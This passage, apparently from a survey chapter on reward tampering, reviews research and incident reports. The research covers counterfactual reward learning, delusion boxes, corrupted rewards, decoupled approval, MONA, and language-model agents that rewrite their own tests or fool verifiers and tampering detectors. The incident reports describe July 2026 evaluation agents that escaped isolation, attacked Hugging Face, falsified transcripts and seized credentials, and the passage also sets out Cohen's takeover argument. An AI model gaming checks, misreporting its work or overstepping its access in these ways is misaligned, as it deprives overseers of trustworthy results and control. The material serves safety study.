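The other way to build an uninfluenceable process uses a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent can't influence its goal if it maximizes the function someone wrote there an hour ago. But if its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. The designers can prevent this by telling it to maximize whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that wouldn't change its goal.

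More generally, the designer picks a fixed safe policy. The agent works out which reward function would have resulted had it followed that policy, then pursues that function in the actual world. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent already knows how she makes corrections, it can predict that she would have changed the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond without visiting her.

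Armstrong and colleagues tested this method on a grid version of the career example. Money was one step from the start in one direction, and a stethoscope was one step away in another. The father was one step from the start and the mother was two. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent gave the two careers' reward functions equal weight until it asked a parent. The safe policy was to visit the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Both agents used Q-learning.

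| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner's behavior | Ordinary learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always "banker", father always "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both always "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
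| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The ordinary learner in the first row wastes time getting an answer it could have predicted, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. Similarly, it avoids asking in the second row because the money still counts for half of 10 as long as nobody has told it to be a doctor.

Under the same assumptions as for the current-reward-function objective, this method guarantees that the agent has only one possible instrumental goal for its actual reward function, which is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This also permits coercive questioning if the answers would help the agent work out what the user would have wanted.

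The counterfactual method depends on the safe policy and on the agent's prediction of how the user would have responded to it. The agent can learn to predict this from experience, provided that the same process produces her responses in the actual and counterfactual worlds, so the designer doesn't have to supply a likelihood. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the safe policy would never have prompted. For example, a user who sees the agent trample her flowers may forbid it to cross the flower bed. If the safe policy would have kept the agent away from the flowers, she would never have thought of the rule, so the agent has no reason to follow it.

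Fixing the goal in this way also doesn't stop the agent from changing the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet, but he would hate being one. If the agent never encouraged him, he would keep wanting to be a poet. An agent that serves the preferences he would have had without it therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates each step of that life at −10. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for users whose preferences can change. Each objective either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the agent should do nothing in many settings.

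Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for what it will learn but ignores the possibility that someone will change how it learns. The agent then has no reason to resist if the user replaces a faulty learning process.

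### The delusion box

An agent with the right reward function can still falsify the function's inputs. Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a program that the agent writes and that can alter every observation before the agent receives it. Since reward is part of these observations, an agent that maximizes reward can program the box to return the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

Suppose the agent isn't sure that the box exists, and gives it probability $p$. Trying to use the box earns an average of at least $p$ per step. If $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without using the box in a world that has one, then not using it earns at most $p\bar r + (1 - p)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

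$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One pursues a goal defined by what it observes, so it uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The other tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself.

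Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Whenever it steps on a certain square, it adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. Stepping there a fifth time removes all the fakes. The agent gets the most reward by adding four fakes and then looking at the goal area.

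An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, since it needs to see where it is going. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent no longer has that reason, so tampering with it becomes more attractive.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that takes in the full history of actions and observations can detect that the agent visited the forbidden square. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable history-based reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably completes the task. This function rewards the agent only as long as the agent's history matches that policy. In the camera grid, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops.

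This is rarely practical, because a designer who knows the right sequence of moves could simply program the agent to make them. The method relies on the designer's solution and the record of what the agent did. A more useful function would detect success however the agent achieved it, but it would again depend on observations that the agent may have falsified.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

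An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its lens may know that the diamond isn't real, so Hibbard proposes calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In one example in *Model-based Utility Functions*, a variable keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a random one. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average reward of 0.875.

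The agent could also make every prediction look correct by writing its own observations. It keeps watching the world instead because, according to its learned model, its predictions would be right with probability 0.875 if it watches, but only 0.5 if it writes its own observations and has to guess. This reason holds only while the world remains partly unpredictable, since an agent with an accurate model of a completely predictable world gains nothing from further observation. Hibbard supports the approach with two examples but gives no general proof.

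The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" must later match something in that model, but it may match nothing or several things. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the model must be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

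An agent whose utility depends on the state of the world can still deceive itself, because its sensor is part of the world. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the utility function equals whatever the sensor reports, so an agent with an accurate model would knowingly rig the sensor. An agent learning its utility function from rewards can't rule this function out, because it fits every reward the agent will ever observe.

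Belief-based rewards also need a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90 percent confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would reward the opposite behavior. An agent that plans for such changes may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, even when an update would improve it. An agent that ignores these changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private.

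Combining this second kind of agent with the current-reward-function objective removes the incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs. The combination relies on the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs may be only numbers inside a neural network. If the function wrongly scores some belief states as success, the agent can get reward by entering those states without completing the task.

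## Corrupted feedback: theory and experiments with decoupled approval

An agent usually can't tell from its reward that the reward is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how well an agent can perform despite this. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper's model treats this accident the same way as deliberate tampering or a badly designed reward, because in each case the agent sees a different reward from the one it should have received.

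### Two worlds that look the same

A corrupt reward Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a corruption function added. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, but where the sensor works, it leaves the reward unchanged. The agent knows neither $\dot R$ nor $C$, and its designers judge it by the true reward.

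Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. Both of these worlds fit what it sees:

| | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen | Where the sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 0.8 | Shower |
| World B | 1 | 0.2 | Kitchen |

The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share $x$ of its time in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, it loses $0.8x$ per step in world A and $0.8(1-x)$ in world B, compared with a robot that knew the truth. At least one of these losses is 0.4 or more. The worst possible robot loses 0.8, so no policy can guarantee less than half of the worst loss.

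Everitt and colleagues prove this in general and call it a no-free-lunch theorem. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows which world it is in. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption makes the observed rewards the same in both. Over $t$ steps, a policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so any increase in one world is matched by an equal decrease in the other.

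### Assumptions that make the true reward learnable

Designers can't prevent large losses just by securing some states, such as the laboratory where they built the robot, and assuming that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with $n$ unsecured states in which an agent that maximizes observed reward loses an average of $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run, or 0.9 with ten such states. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence that a corrupt state's reward is inflated.

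The remedy is to let the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. The information could come from an expert's choices, from stories that describe good and bad outcomes, or from occasional careful evaluations by a person. An agent that can always get from any state to any other can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a secured state or from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 1$, three reports about the shower are enough, for example from the shower, the hall and the kitchen, because at most one is wrong and the majority is right. If the agent can learn every state's reward this way, its average regret falls to zero over time.

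The method still relies on the designer's value for $q$ and assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is. This assumption fits a short-circuited sensor, but if the robot's owner is mistaken about showers, she will give the same wrong answer wherever the robot asks, and the majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues accept that systematic human errors probably need different assumptions. For agents without decoupled feedback, they suggest a partial remedy: choosing at random among high-reward states instead of always choosing the one with the highest reward. This helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

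### Whether an advanced agent would interfere with its reward

The no-free-lunch theorem limits what an agent can learn but doesn't predict whether the agent would look for ways to corrupt its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in a 2022 article, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that a sufficiently advanced agent would. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates and defends the article's six assumptions.

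Suppose an agent receives a reward whenever it wins a simulated chess game. It could explain its rewards in two ways: they come from winning, or they come from a memory cell in a computer that records wins. The two explanations predict the same rewards until something changes the cell without a win. Applied to this case, the assumptions are roughly that the agent:

1. generates hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would;
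2. understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally;
3. has no strong initial bias against the memory-cell explanation;
4. can test the two explanations cheaply;
5. has enough possible actions that it can probably control the cell, unless some theoretical argument rules this out;
6. can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The agent therefore runs the test, for example by changing the cell without winning. If the reward arrives, the memory-cell explanation was more accurate, and the agent starts planning to control the cell. Cohen concludes that such an agent, if it had long-term plans, would take over the infrastructure people could use to stop it, and that everyone would die. Using probabilities he considers optimistic, he estimates at least a 39 percent risk of an existential catastrophe from AI.

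The test shows the agent which explanation predicts the reward it observes, but not which one the designers intended, for the same reason the robot can't distinguish worlds A and B. Better experiments therefore help this agent find the source of its reward without bringing it closer to the intended goal.

Cohen concedes that the third assumption depends on the setting. An agent that has seen only chessboards may strongly favor the explanation that the world is a chessboard, because that is much simpler than a world containing a computer. He expects agents that do useful work in the real world to lack this bias. The fourth assumption is weaker for an agent that cares only about the near future, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about.

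Some critics reject the first assumption as Cohen uses it. They argue that reward shapes an agent's behavior during training without becoming what the agent wants, and that people similarly don't try to maximize the dopamine in their brains. Cohen replies that people are a poor guide because they have innate drives they didn't learn from reward. He also imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward and then do it, which he considers the same as deliberately maximizing reward.

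This example doesn't settle the question, because a player can use the score to learn what a game is about and still not want points from cheating. Such a player behaves differently from a reward maximizer only when they can alter the memory cell. Cohen's argument depends on the agent caring about the reward signal itself at that point, but good performance at ordinary games is compatible with either motive.

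### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a training method that gives agents no reason to tamper. They applied decoupling to actions instead of states. A supervisor rates actions with a number, called approval, that takes their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximize immediate approval.

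In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action and learns from the approval of that action, so an action that corrupts the record can raise its own rating. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes the first, asks the supervisor to rate the second, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose an agent can pick an apple, which deserves an approval of 1, or kick the device that stores its approval, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever the device shows. It currently does each half the time. With ordinary approval, it observes 1 for picking and 10 for kicking, so it learns to kick. With decoupled approval, it kicks half the time whichever action it asks about, so kicking adds an average of 5 to the approval it observes for either action. It observes an average of 6 for picking and 5 for kicking, so it learns to pick apples.

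The general argument uses policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ to make well-rated actions more likely. Let $a$ be the action the agent takes in state $s$, $k$ the action it asks about, and $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true approval of $k$. The action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, where corruption adds $c_{s'}$ to the answer. The algorithm moves $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, by an amount proportional to the observed approval. On average, the update is proportional to

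$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The corruption term splits into two separate averages because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The last average is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

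$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The remaining term is the average update the agent would have made without corruption. If $k$ and $a$ were the same action, as in ordinary approval training, the corruption term wouldn't split and generally wouldn't vanish.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer, whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, an agent might persuade the supervisor that persuasion is good. If kicking the device added 10 only to answers about kicking, an agent that kicked half the time would observe an average of 5 for kicking and 1 for picking, and would learn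 to kick. An agent that kicked less than a tenth of the time would still learn to pick apples. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can work without the assumption as long as self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they don't prove it.

### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues built to drop the secure feedback assumption. All feedback reaches the agent through pairs of blocks rather than a protected reward channel, and the distance between the blocks in a pair represents a number. The agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block of a pair corrupts only the next reading, but moving the other corrupts every later reading.

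In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | What it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
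|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | Reward minus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Approval of a separately drawn action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
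| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Non-embedded | True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline, a non-embedded agent, received the true reward directly, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Its 6 percent rate presumably reflects accidental contact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate and earned nearly as much reward.

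Approval alone accounted for most of the improvement over the standard agent. Agents with ordinary approval gathered apples until they came across a block, then threw it, but they didn't seek out blocks because they optimized only their next rating. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The Q-learning version also needed a correction, because it otherwise updates its estimates more often for the actions on which it requests feedback most often. Without the correction, it tampered in 19 percent of episodes.

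The tampering detector caught every case of tampering when tested on a separate standard agent, but it failed against an agent trained against it. That agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

These results come from two training runs per agent. Most runs had around 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate, so a program supplied the approval, using what the non-embedded agent had learned from secure rewards. The program didn't penalize tampering, so the agents didn't need a supervisor who could recognize tampering in order to avoid it. But the experiment assumed a supervisor who already knew how to do the task well. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions whose results she never saw, because the agent usually takes a different action from the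 one it asks about.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Later work applied the same combination of approval and short-sighted training to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff that no single step would earn. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize

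$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that the agent actually receives later. Using a causal influence diagram, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by misleading the person who gives it.

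The MONA experiments compared the method with ordinary training in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to cheat without altering any tests. It wrote correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. MONA led to lower measured scores, but its code did better on separate high-quality tests.

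The second task was to judge invented loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged these rewrites. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

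In one run of this task, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. The model still encoded nationality in its tone, so the penalty can't have taught it to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent can push in two and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the released data for neural-network agents:

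| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

### What MONA's overseer must not see

Approval has to reflect how good an action looks before its outcome is known. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried approving each rewritten application based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. Short-sighted training no longer rewarded the agent for cooperating with its later self, but this form of approval still rewarded it for cooperating with the copy.

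MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MONA trains the model on approval of the action it took. The ordinary approval agents in REALab were trained the same way, and they tampered when a block was within reach. Decoupling addresses such tampering, at least when the corruption affects all ratings equally. Farquhar and colleagues instead advise designers to make each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately, and to use other methods against single-step hacks. They add that MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired a tendency to cheat from another source might still cheat.

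An agent trained with this method won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players at the time. Cohen objects more strongly to training on people's estimates of how valuable actions are. He argues that such an agent does roughly what a person would do if told to pick the most promising action, and is no more capable or safer than an agent that imitates people. Farquhar and colleagues maintain that MONA can produce more capable agents than imitation can. That is plausible where a person can recognize a good plan that she wouldn't have thought of.

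The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox was calculated from the value of each action for an agent that does the task properly. Real overseers will make mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to complete the task, but planning too far ahead brought the hack back. Even with a lot of noise, at least one planning horizon produced good performance without hacking.

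Heath replaced the perfect approval with two trained classifiers, which estimated the probabilities of intended behavior and of hacking. The agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. An agent that seldom completes the task may have had little chance to discover the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the trained overseer is safe. Heath trained the agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, so the low success rate may reflect the short training as much as the quality of the overseer.

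## Language-model agents that can reach their own graders

The blocks in REALab and the camera in Camera Dropbox are simulated devices that researchers made easy to tamper with. A language model that writes code can often reach a real grader, typically a program that runs the code against a set of tests. The program and the tests are files on a computer that the model may also be able to use.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would rewrite such a file. They trained models on a curriculum of tasks that became progressively easier to game, then gave them a task in which they could edit the code of their own reward function. The models did so in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, though nothing in the curriculum had trained them to. Retraining the models not to game their tasks did not eliminate the behavior, and neither did training them to be harmless.

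*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that the edited files were not used in the actual training. The models changed what looked like their reward function, but their real reward stayed the same.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies, including Denison and colleagues' experiment. Uuk and colleagues score each study on whether it measures what it claims to, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether its results carry over to real use. They give the experiment a middling score on all three. The review covers only one other study of reward hacking, from 2025, and they rate the evidence from the two together as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their main doubt is whether models would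 tamper without a special curriculum or prompt. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover the 2026 work below.

### Write access to the tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

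Both models went through the same three stages in all five training runs. From the first step, many responses rewrote the tests, but with real tests that the models' own solutions failed. After about 10 steps, the models mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with code that checked nothing. Successful tampering dominated the rest of training.

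Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because honest work earned too little reward. When they made the problems easier, the larger model kept solving them honestly, but the smaller one still returned to tampering. They also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering.

Wu and Tang then looked for related patterns in the models' internal activity. Using pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept, they found separate directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction separated tampering from other responses with a score of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Unrelated directions, such as formality, scored between 51 and 57. The other two directions tracked tampering less closely than the shortcut direction, so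 Wu and Tang suggest that the models represented tampering mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

They used this finding to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response with an above-average shortcut score. This suppressed tampering more reliably than removing the shortcut direction while the model was writing. But the penalty makes the shortcut score part of the reward process, so it stops helping if the model learns to tamper without raising that score. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying the model write access is generally simpler.

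### Wrong answers that an intact grader accepts

A model without write access can still earn reward for wrong answers if the tests miss them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with an automated verifier that gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. They assume the verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

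Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is then

$$p_G = p(1-q).$$

Training raises $p$, and the reward doesn't depend on $q$. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The average reward goes up by half, but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

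Hacks that are already common can also become more so, because the verifier rewards them as much as correct responses, and the larger their share, the more strongly training reinforces them. In a simple simulated task, correctness rose when hacks began as 10 percent of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began as 30 percent, and fell throughout when they began as 50 percent.

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect reward hacking from the training record alone, even with every response, reward and model parameter. Suppose the verifier accepts answers X and Y. Both may be right, or only X, or only Y. The verifier gives the same rewards in all three cases, so the training records are the same. The household robot has the same problem with the shower and the kitchen. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses,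 because discouraging Y reduces hacks if Y is wrong but reduces correct responses if Y is right.

The remedy is to add information from outside the verifier by having an auditor check whether some of the accepted responses are actually correct. The training algorithm then makes the hacks the auditor found less likely, but leaves out any part of that adjustment that would change how fast the acceptance rate is growing. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, the probability the adjustment takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

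In the main experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training | Test responses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with an audit of every accepted response | 97.2% |
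| Verifier, with an audit of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the responses from the model trained without audits. The researchers had taught the model some hacks beforehand, so the experiment shows how training amplifies existing cheating, not how often models discover hacks on their own.

The theorem requires accurate audits that cover every hack the model might produce, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's influence. The experiment suggests that much less coverage can be enough, at least when all the hacks are alike.

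### Models that shape their own preference data

Many developers also train language models on human preferences. People, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained on the reward model's scores. The compared responses usually come from the language model itself, so it influences what the reward model learns.

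Hahm and colleagues built a model that exploits this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the model's responses were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by how helpful and harmless they were. When two responses were similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79 percent of the time. But in 41 percent of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while only the rejected response did in 0.12 percent. Human judges produced a similar imbalance.

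The reward model learned to favor the keyword as well as quality. After training on these preferences, the language model mentioned "AI" in practically all of its responses, up from 19 percent. Hahm and colleagues also amplified sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and expressions of self-preservation, in these cases by generating several responses and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

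Four independent reward models preferred responses without the keyword "AI" when the quality was similar, but selecting responses by the models' scores still made the keyword more common because the better responses contained it. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns kept the keyword to at most 59 and 67 percent of responses, but the trained model's responses also improved less. When Hahm and colleagues made responses with and without the keyword equally good, the keyword didn't spread.

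In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this learning process is riggable, because the model's behavior affects which reward function it should expect. The child in their career example influenced the outcome by deliberately asking its mother, but this model didn't need to intend the effect. Hahm and colleagues introduced the link between quality and bias themselves, and it is not yet known whether it arises in ordinary training.

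### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the activity in the incident came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

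Each agent in the test was supposed to work in its own isolated environment, without contact with other agents or the open internet. A shared service was supposed to supply only software packages. OpenAI's infrastructure, other companies' systems and the scoring were also supposed to be off limits. These protections failed, apparently with one exception. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents didn't find a general way to fool the scorer.

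OpenAI also gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The evaluator METR sent investigators to OpenAI to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

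Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would read their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the check to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify the agent. OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the flags would have passed.

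The agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They worked on replacing the target software with easier versions, altering their transcripts and interfering with the grading. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible, so a legitimate solution wouldn't have helped them. OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for solutions online more than METR does.

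The two organizations' findings about the transcripts are also hard to reconcile. METR found that about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined had falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications it noticed were small tests, though more elaborate ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. In the reasoning METR read, the agents always aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

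METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material. They investigated events only up to July 13.

On July 19, agents gained administrative control over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left. According to OpenAI, these agents also obtained credentials for the services that manage its secrets and control access to its cloud systems, and may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI stopped the evaluations after an alert that day.

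OpenAI traced some of this behavior to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

Nobody designed these incidents to elicit tampering, which makes them relevant to Uuk and colleagues' doubt about artificial experiments. But they occurred under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, very long runs and reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test using the instructions and software setup of its public products, attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer.

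### Whether trained models pursue reward

Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show what an ideal planner would benefit from influencing. Critics of Cohen's argument objected that reward may shape a trained model's behavior without becoming its goal, and the same objection applies here. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that, during training, was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. A model can similarly learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about how its grader works.

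The behavior of Wu and Tang's larger model supports this objection. On the easier problems, it could have earned the full reward every time by rewriting the tests, as an ideal planner would have done, but it kept solving them honestly. On the harder problems, both models tried to tamper from the first step, before any reward could have taught them to. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives further evidence from text versions of small grid games, where training locked models into strategies that brought early rewards before they had come across the safe strategy. This happened in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and encouraging them to explore didn't fix it.

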